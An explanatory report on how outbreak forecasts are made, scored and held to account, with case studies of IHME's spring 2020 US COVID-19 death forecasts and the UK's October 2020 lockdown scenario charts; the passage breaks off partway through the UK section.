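# Accountability for machine learning outbreak forecasts in public health decisions

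## How outbreak forecasts are made, scored and used

An outbreak forecast gives probabilities for how many people will fall ill, enter hospital or die from an infectious disease over the coming days or weeks. Hospitals use forecasts to plan beds and staff, health agencies use them to distribute drugs and equipment, and governments have cited them when closing schools or restricting contact between people. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was running a flu forecasting contest, FluSight, by the winter of 2016–17. COVID-19 made forecasting far more public. From April 2020, the COVID-19 Forecast Hub gathered many teams' forecasts of American cases, hospital admissions and deaths, and the CDC drew on them for its own web page.

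Some outbreak forecasts come from machine learning models, which learn flexible patterns from many data series. Most of the forecasts that misled governments during the pandemic came from other kinds of model. The steps from data to decision are much the same for all these models, and so are most of the points where things can go wrong.

### From an admission record to an open ward

In an invented example, a regional health agency wants to forecast how many flu patients its hospitals will admit next week. It starts from admission records, which arrive late. It has 80 records for the week before last and 40 for last week, but it knows from earlier weeks that only 40% of records usually arrive this soon. Dividing 40 by 0.40 gives an estimate of 100 admissions for last week, so flu is still growing even though the number of records halved.

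A nowcast corrects for reporting delays by estimating the present before the late data have arrived. *Baseline nowcasting methods for handling delays in epidemiological data* (Johnson, Tang and colleagues, 2026) presents a simple, general method. It arranges the records in a table with a row for each date of admission and a column for each length of delay. The most recent rows have gaps where records have yet to arrive. The method uses the more complete rows to estimate what share of records arrives at each delay, then fills the gaps. It estimates its uncertainty by repeating this for past dates and measuring the errors. The method assumes that delays stay stable. If a holiday or an overwhelmed hospital slows reporting, the nowcast will be too low, probably in the weeks when an underestimate matters most.

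In the autumn and winter of 2021–22, Germany used thresholds on the "7-day hospitalization incidence" to help decide which restrictions applied. *Post-processing and weighted combination of infectious disease nowcasts* explains that the indicator assigned each patient to the day the health authority registered the infection, even if the patient entered hospital much later. The latest values were therefore always very incomplete, and according to Johnson and colleagues they sometimes took weeks or months to settle.

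Suppose a modelling team uses the corrected count to forecast a median of 100 admissions next week, with a 50% prediction interval of 80 to 120 and a 95% prediction interval of 50 to 170. The team therefore estimates a 50% chance that the true number will fall between 80 and 120, and a 5% chance that it will fall outside 50 to 170.

The region's hospitals can take 120 flu patients a week without opening another ward. The median forecast is below that, so on its own it gives no reason to open one. But the upper end of the 50% interval is 120, so the chance of exceeding capacity is 25%. If managers think a bed shortage is ten times as bad as the cost of opening a ward, they should open it whenever the chance of a shortage exceeds 10%, as it does here. If the team had published a 95% interval of 85 to 115 around the same median, the chance would have been below 2.5% and the ward would have stayed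 closed.

*The Power of Modeling in Emergency Preparedness for COVID-19* describes an American hospital that forecast its COVID-19 occupancy 14 days ahead to decide whether and when to open surge units. The lead time let the hospital move patients into the new units gradually, so that staff could get used to unfamiliar spaces, and avoid keeping half-empty units open. *Forecasting ward-level bed requirements to aid pandemic resource planning* compared statistical and machine learning forecasts with the capacity that hospital staff had planned by judgement. Using the upper 95% limit of one statistical method as the number of beds to prepare was about twice as accurate as the staff's plans. In *Machine learning based forecast for the prediction of inpatient bed demand*, a high forecast is a cue to speed up discharges, postpone planned surgery and order nursing overtime one to three days ahead.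 Unlike closing a country's schools on a projection for three months ahead, these decisions are inexpensive and reversible, rely on short-term forecasts, and show within days whether the forecast was accurate.

### Three kinds of model, and combinations of them

A mechanistic model represents how a disease spreads. The simplest, the SIR model, moves people between three groups: susceptible, infected and removed (recovered or dead). For example, a town of 100,000 might have 80,000 susceptible people and 1,000 infected. Each infected person would infect 0.25 people a day if everyone were susceptible, and one infected person in ten recovers each day. The next day there are 0.25 × 1,000 × 0.8 = 200 new infections and 100 recoveries, so the number infected rises to 1,100. Repeating the calculation for each day traces the whole epidemic. The number infected stops growing once the susceptible share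 falls to 40%, because infections and recoveries then balance. The model therefore produces a turning point, the change from growth to decline, without data from an earlier one.

The model can also be used to answer questions about policy. If the contact rate is halved to 0.125, new infections fall to 100 a day and the epidemic stays level. But someone has to supply the contact rate, which depends on how frightened or tired people will be next month. The simple version also assumes that everyone mixes evenly. Agent-based models relax this assumption by simulating individual people and their contacts, but they have many more parameters to guess.

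A statistical model extends the pattern in past data without modeling how the disease spreads. If admissions over three weeks were 64, 80 and 100, they grew by a quarter each week, and a simple growth model forecasts 125 for the next week. A baseline model forecasts 100 again, with a range of uncertainty based on past week-to-week changes. Forecasters use the baseline as the minimum standard for more complex models.

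A machine learning model has no such fixed form. A boosted-tree model builds hundreds of small decision rules, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. If trained on several winters of weekly admissions from fifty states, it may learn that three weeks of growth in late December usually come before a peak, especially if admissions have already started falling in neighbouring states. Nobody writes that rule down, and it may be impossible to identify afterwards. *Artificial Intelligence for Modelling Infectious Disease Epidemics* (Kraemer, Tsui and colleagues, 2025) describes foundation models trained on hundreds of billions of data points from many fields, which forecasters can apply to disease data without months of specialised model training.

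Statistical and machine learning models are unreliable when a government announces new restrictions, because the relationships in the older data stop holding. *SL-BiLEM* (2026), which presents a model with behaviour built in, gives this explanation for the failure of purely data-driven models. Mechanistic models have the same weakness unless they include the change in behaviour. *Epidemic Forecasting and Behavioral Response Estimation with a Behavior-Coupled SEIR Model* (2026) cites a 2024 review of COVID-19 models that did include behaviour. In that review, 68% of the studies fitted their model to observed data, but only 25% carried out the much harder test of comparing its forecasts with what then happened.

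An ensemble combines several models. If the mechanistic model gives 100, the growth model 125 and the boosted trees 90, a median ensemble gives 100. Suppose one model has a 50% interval of 60 to 80 and another 140 to 160. Averaging the ends gives 100 to 120, an interval as narrow as either model's, over a range to which both models gave low probability. The linear opinion pool averages the probabilities instead, so the combined forecast stays wide and covers both ranges. Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*, chose a version of the pool because they regarded their models as rival hypotheses about the world, whereas averaging the ends treats models as noisy estimates of one truth.

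### Forecast, nowcast and scenario projection

Runge, Shea and colleagues (2024), in *Scenario design for infectious disease projections*, define a forecast as an unconditional prediction. It must account for every change in behaviour and policy that might occur, and how likely each one is. A scenario projection is conditional. It describes what would happen if stated assumptions held, usually without giving the probability of those assumptions. A set of scenarios that covers the main uncertainties can be combined into a forecast if each scenario has a probability. Without those probabilities the set is not a forecast, and a reader who takes the worst line on a chart as the expected outcome has misread it.

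Each kind needs its own test. A nowcast is tested against the final count, which arrives within weeks. A forecast must be scored against whatever happened, even if there was a lockdown nobody expected, because it was supposed to allow for surprises. A scenario projection can miss because its assumptions did not come true or because the model was wrong about what would follow from them.

Howerton and colleagues judged the assumptions separately from the models when they evaluated the months-ahead projections of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub. They first checked whether the assumptions had bracketed reality. If two scenarios assumed that 70% and 80% of people would be vaccinated, for example, the true share should fall between them. They then scored the models only on the scenarios and weeks that had stayed close to events. Scenarios held up for 22 weeks on average before an unforeseen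 variant overturned them, which removed 79 of 400 projection weeks from the scoring. This is a fair test of a model but a lenient test of the advice, because an official who relied on the projection for week 30 got no benefit from its being accurate for a world without the new variant.

### Calibration, sharpness and the weighted interval score

A forecaster is calibrated if events happen as often as the stated probabilities imply. For interval forecasts, the check is coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside the intervals. Out of 200 forecasts with 95% intervals, about 190 outcomes should fall inside. If only 120 do, the forecaster was overconfident. One miss is little evidence of poor calibration, since even a calibrated forecaster's 95% intervals miss about one time in twenty. Coverage averaged over a year can still look good when the intervals hold everywhere in quiet months but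 fail everywhere during a three-week surge.

Coverage alone is also easy to satisfy. An interval from zero to a million will contain next week's admissions every time and help nobody. Forecasts should therefore also be sharp, meaning that their intervals are narrow. The interval score puts both demands in one number. For an interval from l to u that should contain the outcome y with probability 1 − α (so α is 0.05 for a 95% interval), it is

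IS = (u − l) + (2/α)·max(0, l − y) + (2/α)·max(0, y − u)

The first term is the width of the interval. The other terms add a penalty only if the outcome falls outside the interval, in proportion to its distance from the nearest endpoint. A miss adds 40 points per unit of distance for a 95% interval and 4 for a 50% interval, so the penalty is larger when the forecaster claimed more certainty.

Forecast hubs collect several intervals from each team, and Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, set out how to combine them. With a median m and K intervals, the weighted interval score is

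WIS = [½|y − m| + Σ(α_k/2)·IS_k] / (K + ½)

A lower score is better. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub used eleven intervals, but two are enough to show how the score behaves. Forecast A, from the ward example, has a median of 100, a 50% interval of 80 to 120 and a 95% interval of 50 to 170. Forecast B has the same median, a 50% interval of 95 to 105 and a 95% interval of 85 to 115.

If 110 patients come, A's median contributes ½ × 10 = 5, its 50% interval 0.25 × 40 = 10, and its 95% interval 0.025 × 120 = 3. Dividing the sum, 18, by 2.5 gives A a score of 7.2. B is penalized because 110 lies 5 above its 50% interval, but its intervals are narrow enough that it still gets the better score, 5.3.

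If 200 come, B's median contributes 50. Its 50% interval contributes 0.25 × (10 + 4 × 95) = 97.5, and its 95% interval contributes 0.025 × (30 + 40 × 85) = 85.75. These add up to 233.25, and dividing by 2.5 gives B a score of 93.3. A scores 69.2.

| Forecast | Patients admitted | Part of score due to width | Part due to missing low | WIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (wide) | 110 | 5.2 | 2.0 | 7.2 |
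| B (narrow) | 110 | 1.3 | 4.0 | 5.3 |
| A (wide) | 200 | 5.2 | 64.0 | 69.2 |
| B (narrow) | 200 | 1.3 | 92.0 | 93.3 |

B scores better when the outcome is within about 15 of the median, and A scores better otherwise. Comparing only the medians would have rated them equal both times. Splitting the score into penalties for width, forecasting too low and forecasting too high, as the table partly does, also shows what kind of mistake a model tends to make. To compare teams that forecast different weeks or places, evaluators calculate a relative WIS from the ratios between models' scores on the forecasts they share, usually scaled so that the baseline model gets 1. A model at 0.8 had a fifth less error than the baseline.

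The WIS is a proper score, meaning that forecasters get their best expected result by reporting what they believe. Until its 2018–19 season, FluSight used a score that was not proper, because it gave credit for probability placed near the true value as well as on it. Officials found that score easier to interpret, but a team could improve its expected result by misreporting its view.

Proper scores can rank the same forecasts differently, so an evaluator still has to decide which errors matter most. Bracher and colleagues compare two forecasts of hospital beds, with means of 60 and 80, when 190 patients need a bed. The logarithmic score depends only on the probability given to exactly 190, and it ranks the forecast of 60 higher because that forecast is more spread out. The WIS ranks the forecast of 80 higher because it was closer. The *Correction* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2022) gives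 their WIS values as 88.9 for the forecast of 80 and 105.3 for the forecast of 60, where lower is better. A hospital that prepared for the upper end of the forecast of 80 would have had 128 beds, compared with 118 under the other forecast. The WIS seems the better guide in this case, though the logarithmic score's severity has some appeal where a single extreme miss would be ruinous. *When are predictions useful?* (Marshall, Parker and Gardner, 2024) builds the use of the forecast into the score, through a threshold that the evaluator sets for each use.

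### Forecasts that defeat themselves

An epidemic forecast can change the epidemic, because people who expect a surge stay at home and governments impose closures. *A note on the effects of epidemic forecasts on epidemic dynamics* (Record and Pershing, 2020) adds this feedback to an SIR model by letting the contact rate fall as the danger grows. Compared with no reaction, the peak was about 8% lower when the simulated population reacted quickly to current infections and about 12% lower when it reacted to a forecast of the peak. Forecasts that were deliberately too high lowered the peak further, and forecasts that were too low raised it. The percentages depend on the chosen parameters. An exaggerated forecast served the simulated population better than an accurate one, but the simulation left out any harm from the precautions themselves.

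A forecast that influences policy can be impossible to get right, which is a deeper problem for scoring than a few spoiled results. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a simplified example in which a government imposes distancing if the forecast probability of a surge is above one half, and distancing always prevents the surge. If the forecast is 80%, or anything else above one half, the government acts and no surge comes. Otherwise, as with a forecast of 30%, the government does nothing and the surge arrives.

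A forecast can hold whatever the government does if it is conditional, for example predicting a surge without distancing and none with it. Only the prediction for the policy actually adopted can be checked against the outcome. Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary proper scores can still give forecasters a reason to misreport. Suppose distancing makes the outcome certain, while without it a surge has a 50% chance. A forecaster can expect a better score if distancing happens, and so has a reason to overstate the danger of doing nothing. Boeken and colleagues offer two repairs, one of which ties the forecaster's score to the interests of whoever acts on the forecast. Forecast hubs commonly take a cruder approach and keep horizons short, typically one to four weeks, so that new policies have little time to alter the outcome.

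Ortmann (2025), in *Performative paternalism*, points out that the claim "it would have been right if people had not reacted" could be used to excuse any bad model, whatever the death toll. The claim is sometimes sound for a scenario projection. In *Three Ways in Which Pandemic Models May Perform a Pandemic*, van Basshuysen, White and colleagues (2021) note that a projection of what happens without restrictions is not refuted when a government imposes them. The fair test is to compare the outcome with the projection for the policy that the government actually chose. If the modeller published no such projection, there is nothing to check the outcome against.

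The same philosophers suggest that changing the course of an epidemic can count as a success for a model, much as a doctor's warning succeeds if the patient takes up exercise. According to Ortmann, Eric Winsberg and Stephanie Harvard reply that this is never a legitimate purpose for a model, because it lets scientists impose their own weighing of costs and benefits while appearing neutral. The critics have the stronger case on the narrower question of checking forecasts, because once modellers choose numbers for their effect, honest errors can't be told apart from deliberate ones using coverage or the WIS.

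### Who has to answer

In the study of public administration, accountability has a more specific meaning than openness or good intentions. Bovens's 2007 article on European government, *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, describes it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a parliament, court, auditor, professional body or journalist. The actor has to explain and justify some conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. These range from fines to a lost career, and the possibility of them is enough. Publishing data or code does not amount to accountability, because it does not oblige anyone to examine the material or answer questions about it.

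Suppose that in the invented region 200 patients arrived, the extra ward stayed shut, and people died waiting for a bed. Five parties had a hand in that:

- The data providers, here the hospitals and laboratories, answer for whether records were complete and on time, and for warning others when reporting slowed.
- The modellers answer for their assumptions, their testing and their intervals. An outcome of 200 lay outside their 95% range, which by itself is no fault. A record of such misses would be.
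- The hub coordinators answer for which models they admitted, how they combined them and whether they published the scores.
- The health agency answers for choosing this forecast over others and for what it passed on. If it sent up "about 100" and dropped the interval, it removed the one-in-four chance of a shortage that should have opened the ward.
- The elected decision-maker, or the manager with delegated power, answers for weighing the risk against the cost.

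Boden and McKendrick (2017), in *Model-Based Policymaking*, found no formal agreement on the competence or duties of people who model for public health, and no settled view on whether scientists or policymakers should judge if a model is fit for its purpose. They contrast this with drugs and medical devices, which regulators check. *How does policy modelling work in practice?*, a 2025 study covering many countries, asked practitioners for their biggest mistake in using models. One answer was "allowing policy makers to espouse more certainty in the models than existed". By that account, the modellers knew about the uncertainty but the policymakers left it out, so each side could blame the other.

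## The IHME death forecasts of spring 2020

In late March 2020 the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), a research centre at the University of Washington, began publishing forecasts of COVID-19 deaths and hospital needs for every American state. It had built the forecasting model for the university's hospitals, UW Medicine. Within a week officials were presenting it at the White House. The first national forecast was 81,114 deaths over four months, with a 95% interval of 38,242 to 162,106, according to KQED's *Coronavirus Model Used by Trump Administration to Guide Reopening Is Flawed*.

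IHME's model was statistical and did not use machine learning. Most epidemic modellers at the time used mechanistic models. *Descriptive understanding and prediction in COVID-19 modelling* explains that IHME's researchers were dissatisfied with these because they implied millions of deaths and mostly could not show a peak or the effect of people's reactions. Case counts were also unreliable while tests were scarce. IHME instead fitted American deaths to the shape of the death curve in places where the first wave had already peaked.

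### A bell curve with a borrowed peak

For each state, the team started the clock when deaths passed 0.31 per million people and fitted an S-shaped curve to the running total. *Projecting the course of COVID-19 in Turkey*, which used a similar method, writes out the curve. In slightly tidied notation it is

D(t) = (p/2) · [1 + (2/√π) ∫₀^{α(t−β)} e^(−s²) ds]

Here p is the final death toll, β is the day daily deaths peak and α sets how steeply deaths climb. Daily deaths are the slope of this curve, and they follow the bell shape of a normal distribution centred on β.

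A state with a handful of deaths has too little data to estimate all three numbers. The team therefore looked at places past their peak and estimated how the date of the peak depended on how soon the authorities had ordered distancing. At first the only completed epidemic was Wuhan's. By mid-April, 13 places had passed their peak, ten of them in Italy and Spain (IHME team, *Forecasting the impact of the first wave of the COVID-19 pandemic*, 2020). Abraham Flaxman, a member of the team, described this use of data from other places in Nautilus' *Be Wary of a Model That Shows a Decline in COVID-19 Deaths* (2020): "We are assuming it will happen here in much the same way."

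IHME also assumed that the governor of every state without full restrictions would impose them within seven days and keep them until June. In the April version, it assumed they would do so within three weeks.

The team estimated bed demand from its death forecasts. It assumed an admission six days before each forecast death, added survivors using the ratio of admissions to deaths, and assumed that 85% of intensive care patients would be on ventilators. Any error in the death forecasts therefore carried over into the bed estimates.

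### Why the curve fell as fast as it rose

Suppose a hypothetical state's daily deaths follow a bell curve that peaks at 100 and has a standard deviation of ten days. The curve gives 61 deaths a day ten days before and after the peak, and 14 a day 20 days before and after it. Half of the deaths come before the peak. The daily growth rate drops by one percentage point each day, from 20% 20 days before the peak to zero at the peak and −20% 20 days after it, and it continues to drop after that.

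Real epidemics need not follow this pattern. In the SIR example of the previous section, one infected person in ten recovers each day, so the number infected cannot fall faster than 10% a day even if all transmission stops. If distancing holds new infections to 8 a day for every 100 people infected, the number falls by only 2% a day and takes about five weeks to halve.

The IHME team noticed the problem and reported in its April paper that Liguria and New York had much longer peaks than Madrid, for reasons it could not explain. For places with at least 18 days of data, the team began adding together 13 bell curves with peaks two days apart, which could flatten or skew the top of the combined curve. But all 13 had the same width, so once the last one had peaked, the decline steepened much as before. Johns Hopkins' *Forecasting COVID-19 impact on hospital bed-days, ICU-days, ventilator-days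 and deaths*, a review of the March version, concluded that the approach had trouble with slow declines and resurgences. A flexible machine learning model could have dropped the bell shape, but if trained on the same few first waves, it would have had no second wave to learn from.

The fixed shape also narrowed the forecast intervals. If the team cannot tell whether the invented state will peak on day 30 or day 34, the two curves give 61 and 84 deaths for day 40, and 1 and 3 for day 60. The uncertainty shrinks at later dates because every version of the curve ends near zero, although nobody in March 2020 knew whether Americans would still be staying at home in May.

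According to *Curating a COVID-19 data repository and forecasting county-level death counts* (2020), IHME initially used asymptotic confidence intervals for its short-range forecasts. These intervals describe how precisely the data determine the fitted curve, but they leave out the wide scatter of daily counts around it, which an interval for tomorrow's count has to include.

Some of the April figures were implausibly precise. The team put peak ventilator use in the European Economic Area at 28,973, with an interval of 28,868 to 29,085. The width of that interval is less than 1% of the estimate, even though the team had calculated ventilator use from deaths using an assumed share of patients on ventilators.

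### Next-day deaths, state by state

The best-known audit, *Learning as We Go* (Marchant, Samia and colleagues, 2020), compared IHME's forecasts of each state's next-day deaths with the deaths that Johns Hopkins University then recorded, beginning with the forecasts of late March and early April. If the forecasts' 95% intervals had been accurate, deaths in two or three of the fifty states would have fallen outside them on a typical day.

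The University of Sydney's *US COVID-19 deaths "poorly predicted" by IHME model* (2020) reported that actual deaths fell outside the model's predicted range in about 70% of states. That figure was widely repeated, but it describes a day when the model did badly. Across the days checked, the share ranged from about half to three-quarters of states.

Reporting noise probably caused some of the misses. Health departments add deaths in batches and correct old totals, and one Johns Hopkins series shows a negative number of deaths in New York on 19 April. IHME was also more interested in the trend than in any single day. But the noise was visible in the data from the start, and IHME published its ranges as 95% intervals for daily deaths. A next-day forecast is also about the easiest to make, since almost everyone who will die tomorrow is already seriously ill.

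IHME acknowledged the poor coverage and widened its intervals in early April. *Curating a COVID-19 data repository* reports that the new intervals had more than 95% coverage, but notes that IHME had not precisely described how it made them. Marchant and colleagues found that the central estimates got no more accurate, so the improvement in coverage came from the wider intervals.

### Four models for New York

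A second audit, *A Case Study in Model Failure* (Chin, Samia and colleagues, 2020), covered only New York but over a longer period. It compared forecasts of daily deaths between 25 March and 5 June from four models: those of IHME, the forecaster Youyang Gu, the University of Texas at Austin and the Los Alamos National Laboratory. Five of the paper's seven authors had also written the first audit, so it is not independent confirmation of that audit.

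The four teams in the audit had trained their models on three different series of New York death counts, which differed substantially from day to day. Chin and colleagues therefore scored each model against the series its own team had used, as well as against all three. Only 10.2% of forecasts came within 10% of the count in their own team's series.

| Forecaster | First forecast | Deaths outside the 95% interval |
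|---|---|---|
| IHME, original model | 25 March | 45.7% |
| IHME, April revision | 3 April | 26.0% |
| IHME, May revision | 4 May | 47.4% |
| Youyang Gu | 2 April | 31.1% |
| University of Texas | 14 April | 14.6% one day ahead, 67.5% fourteen days ahead |
| Los Alamos | 16 April | 40.0% one day ahead, 9.1% fourteen days ahead |

IHME's April intervals did better in New York because they were very wide, with about 300 to 2,000 deaths a day between the lower and upper bounds, but they still missed a quarter of the outcomes. Coverage was worse for the next day than for a week ahead, both in the original model and after May. Los Alamos's intervals came closest to 95% coverage overall, but its forecasts started in mid-April, after New York had made its main decisions. Gu's intervals missed less often from May onwards.

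Only IHME published early daily forecasts of intensive care beds for New York, the figure that mattered most to hospitals. Every forecast it made from 25 to 31 March for 1 April was far too high, and the true number fell outside even intervals 5,000 to 15,000 beds wide. From the third week of April, its forecasts were too low. In late April, the model predicted that New York's intensive care units would have no COVID-19 patients by mid-May, because a bell curve falls quickly after its peak. A hospital that relied on these forecasts would have overprepared in March and scaled back too early in May.

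### What the forecasts changed

President Trump, who had hoped to reopen the country by Easter, announced on 29 March that federal distancing guidelines would run until 30 April. Deborah Birx, who coordinated the coronavirus task force, said that day that officials had reviewed 12 models and then built their own estimate from reported cases (White House, 2020). She said they learned only afterwards that IHME, working in parallel, had "ended up at the same numbers".

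Two days later, on 31 March, officials showed their evidence to the public (White House, 2020). Birx thanked modellers at Harvard, Columbia, Northeastern and Imperial College London for the figures of 1.5 to 2.2 million deaths without distancing and 100,000 to 200,000 with it. She then used IHME's model to discuss the timing of the peak and warned that "this model assumes full mitigation". Vice President Pence told viewers they had now seen what the president saw before he extended the guidelines.

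The most direct evidence of influence comes from Nautilus, which reports that Birx said she had used IHME's model as part of the effort to persuade Trump. This is consistent with the official account, since a forecast that arrives late can still help persuade someone. But the president had other reasons. The Week's *Trump shifted on COVID-19 after seeing New York morgue trucks* describes television pictures from New York and a chart comparing two million deaths with 100,000 to 240,000. The two million figure did not come from IHME. The model probably helped persuade Trump, but it is unlikely to have been decisive.

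Reporters soon confused the two sets of numbers. Axios (2020) wrote on 12 April that IHME had projected 100,000 to 240,000 deaths before cutting the figure to 60,000, but that range came from the task force. IHME's central estimate had fallen from about 81,000 to about 60,000, which was still well inside its first interval. The mistake mattered because a drop from 240,000 could look like proof that the response had worked. Ruth Etzioni, an epidemiologist at the Fred Hutchinson Cancer Center, told the health news outlet STAT, in a report carried by KQED, that she feared the "overshoot" would be used this way.

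By mid-April the model was reportedly influencing White House thinking about reopening, though the evidence for this is weaker than for its influence in March. If officials took the falling curve as a reason to reopen, they went against the advice of IHME's director, Christopher Murray, who said on television that lifting distancing on 1 May would bring a rebound.

The record of how hospitals used the forecasts is clearer. The IHME team reported that its projections led UW Medicine to recognize immediately that it had to build capacity. The hospitals suspended non-urgent surgery, reconfigured wards and discussed how to ration care if necessary. This is the team's account of its own success, but the decisions were specific and were the kind the model was built to inform.

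Chin and colleagues suggest that forecasts contributed to deaths in nursing homes. On 25 March New York issued a directive under which hospitals discharged more than 4,500 COVID-19 patients to nursing homes, because officials expected the wards to overflow. More than 5,800 people died in the state's nursing homes. IHME made its first forecast on the same day as the directive, so that forecast is very unlikely to have prompted it. If forecasts did lead to the directive, they came from other groups.

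Iowa was unusual in having the model checked. University of Iowa researchers reviewed it for the state health department in *Critique of the IHME Model for COVID-19 Projections* (Brown, Cavanaugh and colleagues, 2020). They found that IHME's estimate of Iowa's total deaths was 138 on 29 March, 1,488 on 1 April and 420 on 6 April, and that none of the three uncertainty intervals overlapped. Theo Vos of IHME had told STAT that such revisions were "well within the uncertainty bounds we predicted". This was false for Iowa but true for New York, where the estimate rose from 10,243 to 16,262 and the first interval reached 26,444.

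The reviewers thought the latest figure was plausible but more likely too low than too high. IHME's website listed distancing as "not implemented" in Iowa while the projection assumed full distancing there, and phone data showed Iowans moving about more than people in most states. The reviewers also called the interval at the end of the epidemic "far too narrow" and attributed this to the symmetric curve. They advised that the model had limited use for policy because it could not estimate the effect of tightening or relaxing Iowa's rules.

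### The defence that the forecasts were conditional

In early April, IHME's central estimate for the whole first wave was about 60,000 American deaths, but the count had reached 107,000 by the end of May. The philosopher S. Andrew Schroeder (2021), in *How to Interpret Covid-19 Predictions*, argues that critics were too quick to call this a failure. In a heading on its website, IHME stated that the projections assumed full social distancing through May, and much of the country never had that. In this report's terms, IHME had published a scenario projection, which cannot be refuted by deaths that occurred under different conditions.

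Schroeder also thinks the number was reasonable for the scenario. Germany, with about a quarter of the American population, had some 9,000 deaths in its first wave. If the projection was right, weaker distancing accounted for the gap of 47,000 deaths by the end of May. On this reading, the White House misused the model by citing a projection for strict and lasting restrictions to support a short extension of much looser ones.

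IHME's own statements make the reading harder to accept. Murray defended the model by saying "We were willing to make a forecast" and expressed surprise that most states had not distanced as assumed. A hospital planning tool also has to be a forecast, since patients arrive under whatever policy the state really has. Schroeder grants that the evidence is mixed and puts more weight on what the website said than on what the modellers believed. (He discloses a past fellowship at IHME and joint work with Murray.)

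Even on Schroeder's reading, the defence covers only errors that people's later behaviour could have caused. IHME put the average time from hospital admission to death at eight days, so no governor's decision could change the deaths recorded the day after a forecast. The next-day errors were therefore faults of the model and its intervals. Later behaviour does not explain the errors in the forecasts of New York's intensive care beds either, because when IHME made them the state was already under strict orders and nearly all the patients who would need a bed on 1 April had caught the virus. In Iowa, the estimate rose more than tenfold in three days, although IHME did not change its assumption of full distancing.

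Schroeder gives a good answer to one objection to the forecast of 60,000 deaths, but nobody can check directly whether the forecast was right for its scenario, because the country never followed that scenario.

### The May redesign and who explained the errors

On 4 May IHME replaced its curve-only model. *Predictive performance of international COVID-19 mortality forecasting models* describes the new model as a hybrid, in which a curve fitted to deaths fed an SEIR-type mechanistic model (an SIR model with an extra group for people exposed but not yet infectious). The next version, according to *The disutility of compartmental model forecasts during the COVID-19 pandemic*, replaced the curve fitting with splines, smooth lines that can take almost any shape. A model that includes transmission can produce a slow decline or a second wave. IHME later published several scenarios, including one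 in which states steadily eased their rules and one with near-universal mask use.

The redesign did not fix the intervals. Marchant and colleagues found that the May version's intervals were narrower and contained fewer of the actual outcomes. IHME had begun smoothing the daily death counts before fitting the model to them, so the intervals described the smoothed trend and left out much of the day-to-day variation in reported deaths.

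IHME explained its forecasts mostly to journalists and on its website, where it summarised what changed with each update. Birx and Fauci told reporters on 31 March that the model rested on assumptions. But the public learned about the seven-day deadline for governors and the June end date from NPR's *5 Key Facts Not Explained In White House COVID-19 Projections* (2020), after its reporters had contacted two of the researchers.

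IHME's *Our COVID-19 forecasting model, otherwise known as “the Chris Murray Model”* (2020) quoted Birx telling a television interviewer that the model was "built as an infectious disease model". The post pointed out that Birx had got the institute's initials wrong, but it did not correct her description of the model, which was wrong because the model did not represent transmission.

The auditors published for a general audience, and only the Iowa reviewers wrote for an agency that had to decide whether to use the forecasts. On 24 March, Governor Andrew Cuomo of New York said that he operated on facts, data and projections. On 25 May he said of the national experts and their models, "They were all wrong."

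## The UK's lockdown charts of 2020 and Omicron scenarios of 2021

On 31 October 2020 the British prime minister, Boris Johnson, announced a second lockdown for England on television. Before he spoke, Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, and Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, presented the evidence. One of Vallance's slides showed four curves of daily deaths for the coming winter. The highest peaked just above 4,000 a day, about four times the worst days of the spring. The others peaked at roughly double the spring level, the BBC (2020) reported.

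Academic groups produced all four curves for SPI-M-O, the modelling group that advised the government's Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE). The curves came from mechanistic models rather than machine learning, but officials can choose, date or explain any model's output badly.

### A worst case from early October

British officials plan for emergencies against a "reasonable worst-case scenario", a pessimistic but plausible future. The existing scenario assumed decisive action in mid-September 2020 to stop infections rising, but by October infections, admissions and deaths had all exceeded its projections, according to SPI-M-O's *Consensus Statement*. McLean had warned the government to expect this within days in a slide dated 20 September (McLean 2023). Four groups did preparatory work for a replacement between 9 and 19 October.

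The scenarios in SPI-M-O's *Long term winter scenarios preparatory working analysis* (2020) assumed that R, the average number of people each infected person infects, started between 1.3 and 1.5, and that winter raised transmission by about 10%. They also assumed that the government added nothing to its early October measures, so they left out the local tiers of restrictions that began in the middle of that month. They treated immunity after infection as permanent, so the modelled epidemic peaked only when too few people were left to infect. SPI-M-O's broad conclusion was that, with no change of policy, the epidemic would peak in December at about 2,000 deaths a day.

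The top curve came from Public Health England and the University of Cambridge. By the day of the press conference, anyone could compare its first weeks with what had happened. Howdon and Heneghan (2020) did so in *SAGE models overestimation of deaths*, using software to read approximate values off the chart.

| Modelling group | Deaths implied for 1 November 2020 |
|---|---|
| Public Health England and Cambridge | 1,000 |
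| Imperial College London | 486 |
| London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine | 266 |
| University of Warwick | 234 |
| Actual daily average | just over 200 |

Leaving out the tiers cannot explain the top curve's error. According to SPI-M-O, past infections determine much of what happens over the next three weeks. Most people who died around 1 November had caught the virus before the tiers could have had much effect. The curve was wrong about the epidemic almost from its starting point, so the error was in the model or its inputs.

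The Cambridge unit's regular projections were already falling. On 12 October it projected 588 deaths for 30 October, on 21 October it projected 324 for 31 October, and on 28 October it projected 241 for 5 November. Howdon and Heneghan, who criticised the chart, praised the unit's regular updates.

Vallance's slide still showed the model's old run. According to the BBC's report *Covid: Regulator criticises data used to justify lockdown*, the model had already produced a lower estimate, and deaths were known at the time of the briefing to be about a quarter of the curve's level. Improving the model could not have prevented this mistake, because the lower estimate already existed and nobody put it on the slide.

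Vallance did call the curves scenarios, and the UK Government's *Slides to accompany coronavirus press conference* (2020) include a line in capitals saying they are not predictions or forecasts. Then Johnson (2020), in *Prime Minister's statement on coronavirus (COVID-19)*, told viewers that the models "now suggest" deaths could reach "several thousand a day" without action. He did not mention that the figure came from worst-case planning and was weeks old. "Several thousand" also fitted the top curve much better than the other three.

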